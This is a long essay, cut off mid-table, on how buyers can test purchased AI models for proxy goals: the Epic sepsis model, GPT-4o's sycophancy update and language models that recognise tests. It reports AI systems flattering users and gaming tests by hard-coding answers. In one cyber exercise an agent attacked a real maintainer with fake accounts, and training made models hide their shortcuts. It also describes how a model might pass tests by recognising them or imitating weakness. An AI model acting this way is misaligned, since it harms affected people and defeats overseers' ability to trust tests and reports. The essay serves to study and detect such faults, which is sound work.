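Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients and reported the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63. With an alert cut-off of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis.

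They also reported a number that comes closer to what a hospital wants from such a model. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study and stressed that staff would otherwise have missed these patients. Whether 38 alerts is too many for one such patient depends on how much work each alert causes.

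The two AUROC figures differ largely because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model that predicts what clinicians are about to do would score well under that definition, even though clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. The researchers used a definition closer to the ones that Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use.

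This new key still gave the model credit for alerts that came after staff had become suspicious but before the patient met the definition. The study by Kamran and colleagues, described at the start, removed that credit. The share of patients the model caught fell along with the AUROC:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients with an alert | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
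| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these stays, so picking patients at random would also have been correct about 5% of the time.

Repeating the test for each kind of order gives some idea of which one matters most. The AUROC was 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before a blood culture order, and 0.61 when they counted only scores from before an order for intravenous fluids. Doctors often order a culture because they strongly suspect sepsis, so it makes sense that the culture mattered more. A buyer could use such results to decide which conflict cases to build first.

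Part of the fall comes from having less information early in a stay. Staff had typically placed 22 orders when they first ordered something that suggested sepsis, and 79 by the time the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Kamran and colleagues therefore divided the patients into five groups by how much information the model had. It did worse before treatment in every group, although the gap was smaller for patients with more orders. The AUROC of Epic's model also fell by 0.06 more than that of a simple comparison model that used no orders, which is a rough sign of how much Epic's model relied on what staff had done.

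A buyer who repeats this test should also cut off the records of patients without sepsis at similar times. Half of the sepsis patients in Michigan met the criteria within five hours of arriving, whereas the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours. If testers use each patient's highest score, a good model could look bad because the longer stays give patients without sepsis many more chances to reach a high score.

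The test required no access to the model's weights. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) explains that the model had already scored the patients during their hospital stays, so the researchers only had to retrieve the scores. Many other hospitals with the model would have had the same kinds of scores and time stamps.

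Epic responded to this study in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, saying that other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes. One of these was probably MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. Its doctors found that emergency patients got antibiotics faster, and spent more days alive and out of hospital, when staff could see the model's warnings. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

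A model that follows staff suspicion could still speed up treatment. For example, a nurse might send off a culture and then be called away to other patients, while the alert prompts a pharmacist to get the antibiotics sent. A hospital that mainly wants faster treatment might reasonably accept the model based on the MetroHealth results, but if it wants to find patients nobody is worried about, it needs a test that counts them.

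Singh's account suggests that the first version's main fault was misspecification, because its labels reflected when clinicians acted. The model may also have misgeneralized somewhat, since Epic trained it on records from three organisations, where the link between orders and illness may have been different. Plain loss of skill probably contributed too. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to recognise in people who are already very sick.

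### The answer key for the second version

Epic trained the second version on a standard definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, and hospitals can train it further on their own records. Wong and colleagues compared both versions on 227,091 hospital stays. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems, and the second did better at every one. The second version's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when they counted only scores from before staff had recognised the illness. This is fairly good evidence that the new version relies less on staff suspicion, or at least doesn't need it.

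*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes a test that a careful buyer can run before using such a model. In 2024, Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, ran the second version for more than five months, scoring patients every 15 minutes without showing clinicians the scores. Over 198,494 visits, the model's AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition of sepsis. With a pass mark of 0.90, it would have passed under only one of the three definitions.

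Keeping alerts silent matters because a visible alert can change the outcome the model is scored against. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient may meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues, who studied the model in live use, acknowledge that this could have inflated its measured accuracy. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals switched versions, which makes a large effect less likely.

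The Massachusetts researchers also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test and found that leaving out scores from after orders for cultures and antibiotics made little or no difference. But their Sepsis-3 definition dates sepsis from the first qualifying culture or antibiotic. Nearly all scores from before the onset of sepsis therefore also come from before those orders, so there were few left to exclude. There was a small fall under only one definition, which dates sepsis from the patient's physical condition.

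A lactate test, which measures a sign of poor blood flow, is more informative here because it does not set the onset time under Sepsis-3. Counting only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, which might mean the model relies on the order. However, a measure of how often alerts are correct rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This measure tends to rise when sepsis is more common among the patients compared, so the cut-off may also have left a different mix of patients who were harder to tell apart. A hospital could settle the question by comparing matched patients with and without lactate orders.

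A definition can also put the onset of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the onset under the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert three hours before the Sepsis-3 onset looks early, but it would come four hours after the average time these clinicians chose.

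*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) gives a general reason for such problems. Decision makers usually want to know what would happen under conditions that differ from those in the records. A hospital wants to know which patients would deteriorate without intervention, but its records show what happened after staff intervened. Suppose 100 patients are heading for sepsis and staff treat 30 of them so early that they never meet the definition. A model that flags all 100 has done what the hospital wants, but scoring it against the records counts 30 of its alerts as false alarms.

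A panel of doctors who judge the charts without seeing the orders can avoid much of this, though the panel has to guess how patients whom staff treated early would have fared without that treatment. If a hospital cannot afford a panel for every case, it can score the model under several definitions and have doctors review the cases where the definitions disagree.

The scoring also has to match how staff will receive the alerts. Many hospitals suppress further alerts for some hours after one goes off. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour suppression period, the second version's AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53. An early false alarm can block a well-timed alert for a patient who later develops sepsis. A hospital could therefore accept a good model after a silent test and then make it nearly useless by changing how long alerts are suppressed.

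### A chatbot update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was too agreeable. Besides flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests that the update had passed.

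Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might do. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

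Some of OpenAI's expert testers talked with the model and noticed that something was slightly off, although several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the good results from the trial over the testers' impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

The trial was a poor check because its scoring resembled part of the training. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. The trial measured, among other things, how often users gave a thumbs-up. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on that measure whether or not its answers were good.

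In its first statement about the problem, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who asks about leaving a job to sell handmade candles may be delighted with an encouraging answer but six months later regret following it, which a rating given immediately cannot reflect.

After the release, OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said that behaviour problems could block a release even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to what expert testers notice and to announce even subtle updates.

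A buyer could have tested for this with pairs of prompts. Suppose the benefits office uses a chatbot to check draft decision letters, and its testers write 100 drafts that leave out the deadline for an appeal. They submit each draft twice, once with a note saying the user is proud of it and wants to send it today, and once with a note saying a colleague has doubts about it. Suppose the model points out the missing deadline in 94 of the drafts when the note mentions a colleague's doubts, but in only 61 when it mentions the user's pride. The model is then probably giving some weight to the user's feelings, because the letters are the same in both versions and the right answer does not depend on taste.

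Knowing when to test would have been harder. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so a buyer would have had to test regularly to catch the change. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the release, but this did not help because no test for sycophancy could stop a launch.

### Agreement with experts and passing software tests

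A buyer can easily build a proxy into its own answer key. Suppose a hospital wants software that recommends cancer treatments and scores each product by how often it agrees with the hospital's doctors on 1,000 past patients. If the doctors chose the best treatment for 900 of them, a product that always finds the best treatment scores 90%, while one that perfectly imitates the doctors scores 100%. To tell which product is better, the hospital would need independent experts to review the 100 patients on whom the two disagree.

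Agreement is a reasonable measure if the hospital wants software that gives its usual advice when no specialist is available, but a poor one if the hospital hopes to improve on that advice.

Programs that write software raise the same problem, because the buyer often scores them with automatic tests. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair 200 faults in its payroll system and lets the agent read the test for each one. One test checks that an employee on $20 an hour, with time and a half after 40 hours, earns $950 for 45 hours. The agent could pass this test by writing the overtime rule or by adding a line that returns 950 whenever the hours are 45.

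The company can check by running tests that the agent has not seen, using inputs of 43 or 52 hours. If 190 of the repairs pass the visible tests and only 130 of those pass the new ones, 60 repairs work only on the visible tests. Some of those may be honest mistakes, so somebody should read the code. A line that contains a test's exact answer is much stronger evidence of a wrong goal than a rounding error. If the vendor trained the agent by rewarding it for passing visible tests, the wrong goal would be a case of misspecification.

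### How far the cases show goal misgeneralization

| | Health-risk score | Epic's first sepsis model | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Find patients in greatest need | Warn of sepsis before staff notice it | Give helpful answers without flattery |
| Proxy | Cost of care | Signs that staff suspected sepsis | Users' immediate approval |
| Reassuring result | Cost looked like a good measure of need | AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 | Good fixed tests and a popular trial |
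| What revealed the fault | Counting illnesses at equal scores | A different definition of sepsis, then a cut-off at the first order | Expert testers' unease, then public use |
| Could a buyer have tested for it? | Yes, with scores and diagnoses | Yes, and a customer's researchers did | Yes, with paired prompts, once it was available |
| Likely fault | Misspecification | Mostly misspecification | Mostly misspecification |

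None of these is a clear case of goal misgeneralization. The health-risk program did what its labels rewarded, and Epic's first model probably mostly did too. OpenAI also attributed its model's behavior to the rewards, but called this an early assessment. Agreeable answers may have earned high ratings in casual conversations, and the model may then have also given them in serious ones, where the combined rewards would have discouraged them. That would be misgeneralization, but OpenAI's account does not give enough detail to tell whether it happened.

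The cases therefore show that a buyer can expose a proxy by scoring the model against different labels, but they are weaker evidence of how often purchased models misgeneralize. The hip-fracture model described earlier may be closer to goal misgeneralization, since its labels recorded fractures, but it was a research model that no hospital had bought.

### The faults that nobody found

Researchers could expose the two medical models with data that hospitals already had, but many other wrong goals may be harder to find. People can only write about the faults they have found, and they are more likely to find the easy ones. Suppose purchased models contain 100 faults that a simple change of scoring would reveal and 100 that are much harder to detect. If buyers find 80 of the first kind and 5 of the second, 94% of the known faults will be easy ones, although easy faults make up only half of the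 total.

The circumstances of the known cases were also unusually favourable to detection. The University of Michigan had researchers who could question a vendor's definition of sepsis and tens of thousands of hospital stays to test it on. The health-risk researchers could compare costs with diagnoses. GPT-4o had many users, who quickly encountered the problem. A small hospital with a less popular product has none of these advantages, and surveys show that many hospitals do not check a model's accuracy on their own patients.

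Published checks cover only a small part of actual use. TechTarget reports that researchers at Northwell Health searched for outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools from January 2018 to August 2025 and included 22 studies, covering 34 sites. But Epic told Wong and colleagues that 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model alone. Some hospitals may have run good tests and not shared the results, which would not help the next buyer.

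Vendors also keep some results private. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that Wong, Otles and colleagues criticised the growth of confidential performance documents that no independent reviewer has checked. Published studies can also omit details that buyers need. The health-risk study named neither the program nor its developer, so a hospital could not tell from the study whether it was using the same product.

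Some faults may go unnoticed because the outcome that would reveal them never enters the buyer's records. If the benefits office's model puts a badly written letter at the bottom of the pile, the claimant may give up or move in with relatives before anyone reads it. The office's files would then show a closed claim and no sign of hardship, and a test scored against those files would count the low ranking as correct. To find such cases, the office would have to pick low-ranked letters at random, have caseworkers read them straight away, and contact the writers.

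## Whether behaviour in the test carries over to use

The fourth premise of the acceptance argument is that the model behaves in use as it did in the test. This can fail because the ward changes, the vendor changes the product, or a language model responds differently to inputs that look like a test. A hospital can then be wrong to rely on the result even if it had the right conflict cases, enough of them and a sound answer key.

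### When the ward changes

Most published figures on changing conditions compare different hospitals. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, found that the AUROC was often 0.05 to 0.1 lower on patients from outside the data used to build the model. Possible reasons include differences in patients, laboratory ranges, coding habits and working routines, all of which can also change within one hospital.

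OpenAI has measured such changes over time in ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in conversations with the GPT-5 models. The rates often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Whatever the cause, a customer who measured a rate in the first week could have had the wrong figure a month later.

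In *Nature Medicine* in 2023, Youssef and colleagues proposed replacing one-off external validation, which tests a model on data from outside the place where it was developed, with recurring local validation. Others would keep external validation and add repeated checks. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool used outside its original setting, but accepts that no tool is ever "fully validated" and that the tests must be repeated as patients and care change. *Toward real‐world deployment of machine learning for health care* recommends continual monitoring in addition to external validation.

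Test results from other hospitals can help a buyer decide which product to try, but they can't show how early the buyer's own staff order blood cultures. The buyer needs local results for that, and local results go out of date.

Recurring validation still detects a new fault only after the model has missed patients, but a hospital that has already tested conflict cases can get an earlier warning. In the matched test, the model missed 12% of ill patients with orders and 58% of those without. If 20 of every 200 ill patients have no orders when the model scores them, it misses about 17% of ill patients overall (0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 58%). If that number rises to 80, as in the example of the cut in night nurses, it will miss about 30%. The hospital can count each month how many ill patients had no orders when they were scored, and use that count to estimate the overall miss rate. The estimate assumes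 that the two error rates stay the same, so the hospital still needs to repeat the full test occasionally.

### When the vendor changes the product

A vendor can change a model's weights, its standing instructions, the documents it consults, its tools or the cut-off for an alert. After any of these changes, the system in use is no longer the one the buyer accepted.

A model's behaviour can change greatly between versions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran eight language models through the same 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to parties outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate fell from 60% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7%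 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the filters against cyber misuse, so these are not the rates an ordinary customer would see. But a buyer who accepted GPT-5.5 on such a test would have had little reason to trust its successors.

The remedy is to keep a fixed set of cases and rerun it after each update. Suppose the benefits office keeps 100 conflict letters and 100 matched ordinary letters. It records the model version, instructions and settings with every run. It also runs the unchanged system twice, to see how many answers differ by chance. Then the vendor updates the model, and the office compares the results letter by letter (the figures are invented):

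| | Conflict letters | Ordinary letters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors before the update | 10 | 5 |
| Newly wrong | 15 | 4 |
| Newly right | 3 | 3 |
| Errors after the update | 22 | 6 |

If the update had made no real difference, a split as uneven as 15 to 3 among the conflict letters would occur less than 1% of the time. The ordinary letters show no such pattern, so the new version probably relies more on tone. If errors had risen equally in both columns, lost skill would be a better explanation. Somebody should still read the 15 letters, because they may have something else in common.

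The office should run the set on a schedule as well as after announced updates. Even if the contract requires notice of changes, the vendor may not think a particular change is worth reporting.

To predict how often faults will occur in use, the office also needs a random sample of real letters to run through the new version before switching. Williams and colleagues tested such a method. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading program then counted the misbehaviour.

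For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the kinds where it could be compared with a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, it was right 92% of the time and the prompts were right 54% of the time. Those prompts test whether a new model repeats old failures, but the model may have different ones.

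The method did less well for GPT-5.4, where little had changed. Its forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It also underestimated a kind of cheating known as "calculator hacking", predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment, especially the model's tools, did not match the real one. A buyer should therefore rerun its cases through the whole product, with the instructions and tools its staff use.

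### Keeping the cases secret when the vendor runs the model

Many closed language models run on the vendor's computers, so testing one sends the vendor a copy of the cases. If the vendor trains later versions on customers' inputs, those versions may do better on the fixed set without doing better on other letters. Even a well-meaning vendor could cause this by treating the office's failed cases as bugs to fix.

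The office can ask for a contract that forbids training on its inputs, and report faults by describing them with a few examples. It should also keep a reserve of letters it has never sent. Suppose a new version gets 4% of the old conflict letters wrong but 25% of the reserve ones, which caseworkers judged equally difficult. The model has probably learned the old letters, and the office should go by the 25% figure. Reserve letters are no longer secret once used, so the office needs to write a few more for each update.

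A hospital that runs a risk score on its own computers has less reason to worry, because it can keep its test records on site.

### Wrong goals that need no concealment

Plain goal misgeneralization does not require a model to recognise a test. The urgency score that follows clinicians' worry responds to their orders in the same way in the test and on the ward. If it passes the test but performs badly on the ward, either the test had too few cases where worry and urgency conflict or the ward has changed. Better test cases will expose the fault, because the model does not change its behaviour to pass.

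Concealment also requires the model to distinguish tests from use, at least some of the time, and to behave better in the tests. It might do so because failing would obstruct a goal it pursues, or only because training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests.

This is a real concern for large language models, especially agents that work for hours with tools and can examine their surroundings. It is a much smaller concern for the urgency score, because that model receives a row of measurements and was not trained on anything about vendors, buyers or acceptance tests. It could still react to a planted trigger or to a quirk of synthetic records, though testers can deal with the quirk by using real records. The benefits office's letter sorter is between these two cases. If it is a language model, it may detect that a letter reads like an exercise, but it has little other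 evidence that it is being tested.

Recognition can also make behaviour worse. A model that treats its surroundings as a simulation may take risks because it expects no consequences.

### How well language models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine leading language models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues then built a newer collection of 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each record, including whether anyone would suffer if the answer were subtly wrong.

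The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each closed family, the newest model scored highest. The AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's models, from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic's and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's. These figures depend somewhat on the materials, since all the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use.

Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. This limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Even if a model can recognise tests, it does not necessarily behave differently in them.

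A model that hides a wrong goal and can tell tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.88 would have to misbehave less often in real use to reduce its chance of being caught in tests. Suppose its estimate of how likely it is to be in a test follows bell curves of the same width for tests and for real use. If it misbehaves whenever real use seems more likely, it will misbehave in about a fifth of tests, and 50 independent tests will almost certainly catch it. If it misbehaves only when it is very sure that it is in real use, it could do so in about a quarter of real cases but only 1% of tests, and 50 independent tests would have about a 40% chance of catching it.

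Test cases often share a format, so a model that recognises one as a test may recognise them all. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) sorted the reasons that small models gave for calling something a test into categories, which included the formatting of the task and memory of the material. This is another reason to keep test cases secret and to vary their format.

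Using real inputs seems to make a model less likely to suspect a test. When Williams and colleagues reran real conversations, the model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in live use, and far less often than in traditional tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model called Beam mentioned being tested at similar rates in safety tests and in real use, except in a test of attempts to get round its safeguards.

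These comparisons count only what a model writes. *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and prompts from real use.

The benefits office could mix its conflict letters with the day's real ones and send them all through the same account in the same format. It would have to keep the test results out of the caseworkers' queue. Real letters rarely contain the conflict being tested, so the best test letters are probably real ones with a few details changed.

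The office could also submit each letter twice, once with a line saying that it is part of an evaluation, to check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If the model ranks the rambling letters correctly only when that line is present, its ordinary test results probably also overstate how well it will perform in use. If the line makes no difference, the office has learned less, because the model may have recognised both copies as tests.

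### A replayed cybersecurity test

An incident at AISI shows how hard it can be to interpret a model's behaviour in a test. In July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5, which had access to the real internet, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

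During the run, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped the model. Just before the point where it submitted the code, they added up to 16 details to the summary of earlier work it relied on. These details suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue, with a program imitating the internet. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

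After about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three of the models, including Mythos 5.

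A buyer should therefore not accept an agent on the basis of good answers about what it would do. To find out whether an agent will email a claimant's landlord without permission, the benefits office has to give the agent a simulated mail system and a task in which that email would help, and see whether the agent sends it.

The incident does not look much like concealment, since Mythos 5 behaved badly in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's reasoning leaned towards whatever would let it finish the task. That would fit goal misgeneralization if training had rewarded finishing tasks where this rarely conflicted with staying within limits. But they lacked information about the training and call their evidence for the cause indirect.

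The fall from 60% to 0.3% between versions is also hard to interpret, because AISI could not tell whether newer Claude models had become better behaved or better at spotting tests of their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). Mythos 5's reasoning included the possibility that it was in such a test in only 2% of runs of the 100 exercises, and newer Claude models' reasoning did so much more often. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its output included a statement that the results from its tools were fabricated, so it might have acted differently with real results.

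Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible for a buyer too, because some models also say they are in a simulation during real use, and the office cannot rely on a model that behaves well only when it believes the consequences are real.

### Why failing a task does not prove a missing ability

A buyer may want to show that a model cannot do something. Suppose the benefits office wants a letter sorter that cannot tell from a claimant's wording whether they grew up abroad, so that it cannot treat those claimants differently. The office gives the model 200 letters and asks it to guess which claimants grew up abroad. If it gets 190 right, it clearly has the ability, but if it gets only 100 right, it may lack the ability or may have it and answer as though it didn't.

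Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that behaviour alone cannot always settle this. He describes a model by the distinctions it draws between inputs. Let P(x) stand for everything a model picks up from an input x, and E for the rule that turns this into an answer. Take a sharp model B and a weaker model C, and suppose that B can tell apart any two inputs that C can. Then B's information is enough to work out C's, so there is some function h with

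$$P_C(x)=h(P_B(x))$$

B can therefore use C's rule and give the answer

$$E_C\big(h(P_B(x))\big)=E_C\big(P_C(x)\big)$$

which is exactly C's answer, for every x. No tester who sees only answers can distinguish B from C, however clever the questions.

A weak model, however, cannot pass for a sharp one on a thorough test. If two letters look identical to C, it has to give the same answer to both, so it will get at least one wrong if they need different answers. Passing shows that a model can draw at least certain distinctions, but sets no upper limit on what else it can do. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model is cooperating.

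Harder questions do not remove the problem, because a model that perfectly imitates the right goal will pass those too. Looking for suspicious failures can even lead the buyer to suspect the wrong model, since weak but honest models fail, while a successful imitator does only what the tester expects.

The proof shows that such an imitation is possible, but not that any real model could produce it. B would need information about how C behaves and the ability to compute C's answers. An imperfect imitation might show odd patterns, such as failing easy letters and passing hard ones, but the tester would need to know what results a genuine lack of ability produces. The result also applies to models that carry no memory from one question to the next.

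It matters less for a buyer's decision than it might seem, because if B answered like C on every input, in use as well as in tests, claimants would be no worse off than with C. The danger is that B imitates C only in the test, so the buyer must again ask whether the model can recognise a test. Assuming cooperation is usually reasonable for an ordinary risk score, which has no means of adapting to its tester.

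### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a buyer who can read it might look there for the real reason for a decision. If the letter sorter writes "this is from a solicitor, so it goes first", testers have found a likely proxy. Reasoning that mentions only hardship is much harder to interpret.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's longer safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, wording related to these shortcuts fell by 61%, while solution features associated with them became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the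 model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. It would mention about 89 of them in its reasoning at the start and 80 at the end, while the number it left out would rise from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would report a modest improvement, although the model was taking more shortcuts. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty in the first run probably made the model mention them less often.

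A buyer cannot tell from outside whether this happened to the model it is buying. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at another company ("CoT" means chain of thought, the written reasoning). It warns that later models can inherit the habit if developers use an affected model's reasoning to begin their training. The office can ask the vendor whether any training rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning, including the training of earlier models whose outputs the vendor reused.

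Reasoning can also mislead without leaving anything out. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A monitor that accepted such arguments would conclude that the model was acting within its limits.

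Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without the written reasoning. They had the full text, whereas many buyers get a summary or nothing. The office should use whatever reasoning it can get to identify suspected proxies. If the reasoning mentions a solicitor's letterhead, testers can run the same letters with and without one, and they should run this comparison even if the reasoning never mentions it.

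## What access to weights and training data adds

Testers can check whether a solicitor's letterhead moves a letter up the queue only if they suspect that it might. Better access might give them more ideas about what to test, or show directly what a model responds to. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need both the model's weights and the documents, code and training data behind it. Their argument covers every kind of harm from AI, and only part of it applies to finding a proxy.

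### Why inputs and outputs may not be enough

Casper and colleagues argue that there are too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and their conclusions depend on those guesses. For example, a hospital that never suspects that the nurses' observation schedule is a proxy will not build a conflict case for it. The bounds on black-box testing described earlier show the same problem in the worst case.

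Black-box testers also can't examine the parts of a system separately. Suppose the letter sorter combines a filter that removes abusive letters with a language model that ranks the rest. If letters from angry people facing eviction never reach the top, the benefits office can't easily tell which part is responsible. It can still reject the product, but the vendor may repair the wrong part.

Casper and colleagues also distrust explanations based on outputs alone. A language model's account of its own decision often differs from what drove it, and methods that change an input and observe the output can misidentify the cause. The hospital's sham edits guard against one such mistake, which is blaming the missing order when the model is only reacting to a gap in the record.

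These points show that black-box tests cannot guarantee that a model has no faults. Casper and colleagues qualify this by saying that a finite number of queries gives no guarantee "without additional assumptions". A hospital that tests for one named proxy does make such assumptions, for example that the model treats other patients much like those in the test. Their argument is therefore stronger against an open-ended search for faults than against this kind of test.

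### What the weights would show

With the weights, a tester can calculate in one pass how a small change to each part of an input would affect the output, instead of trying the changes one by one. This makes searching for failures much more efficient. The hospital would gain little, because it can already test changes to every field of its records in minutes without the weights. For language models, these searches often find text that looks like nonsense to people. Such text proves that someone could make the model fail, but claimants won't write it in their letters.

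In the simplest models, the weights reveal nothing that the outputs do not. Suppose the urgency score, before conversion to a scale of 0 to 100, is a weighted sum of the fields in the record:

$$z=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$$

Here x_j is the value of field j, w_j is its weight and b is a constant. Let field k be 1 if staff have ordered a blood culture and 0 otherwise. If the hospital runs the model on the same record with and without the order, the two values of z differ by exactly w_k. A larger model has no single weight for the order, because the order's effect depends on the rest of the record. Someone who holds the larger model's weights must work out the combined effect of a great many numbers.

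Researchers try to do this by studying the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a language model panders to users' politics. The auditor trains a small program to guess from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program can't tell, that is better evidence that the model ignores the user's politics than a set of even-handed answers would be.

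A successful guess would prove less, because the culture order is an input to the urgency model, and the model's internal activity may well reflect the order even if the order hardly affects the score. To test whether the order affects the score, the auditor would have to alter that activity and see whether the score changes, which is much like deleting the order from the record.

Internal access is more valuable when testers cannot change one feature of the input without changing others. A scanner affects the whole X-ray image, and a lawyer's tone runs through every sentence of a letter. An auditor who could find and suppress the activity inside a fracture model that correlates with the scanner might learn whether the model depends on it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and still under development.

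White-box access also lets a buyer train the model further. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a model with a wrong goal still has the capability the intended goal requires, so a little extra training should bring out that capability. A vendor can allow this without sharing the weights, as OpenAI did when it let customers train GPT-3.5 further through an online service.

### What the training data would show

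The training data can show whether the model ever had much reason to distinguish illness from staff worry. Suppose two vendors each trained an urgency score on 100,000 patients and are willing to supply these invented counts:

| Patients in the training records | Vendor A | Vendor B |
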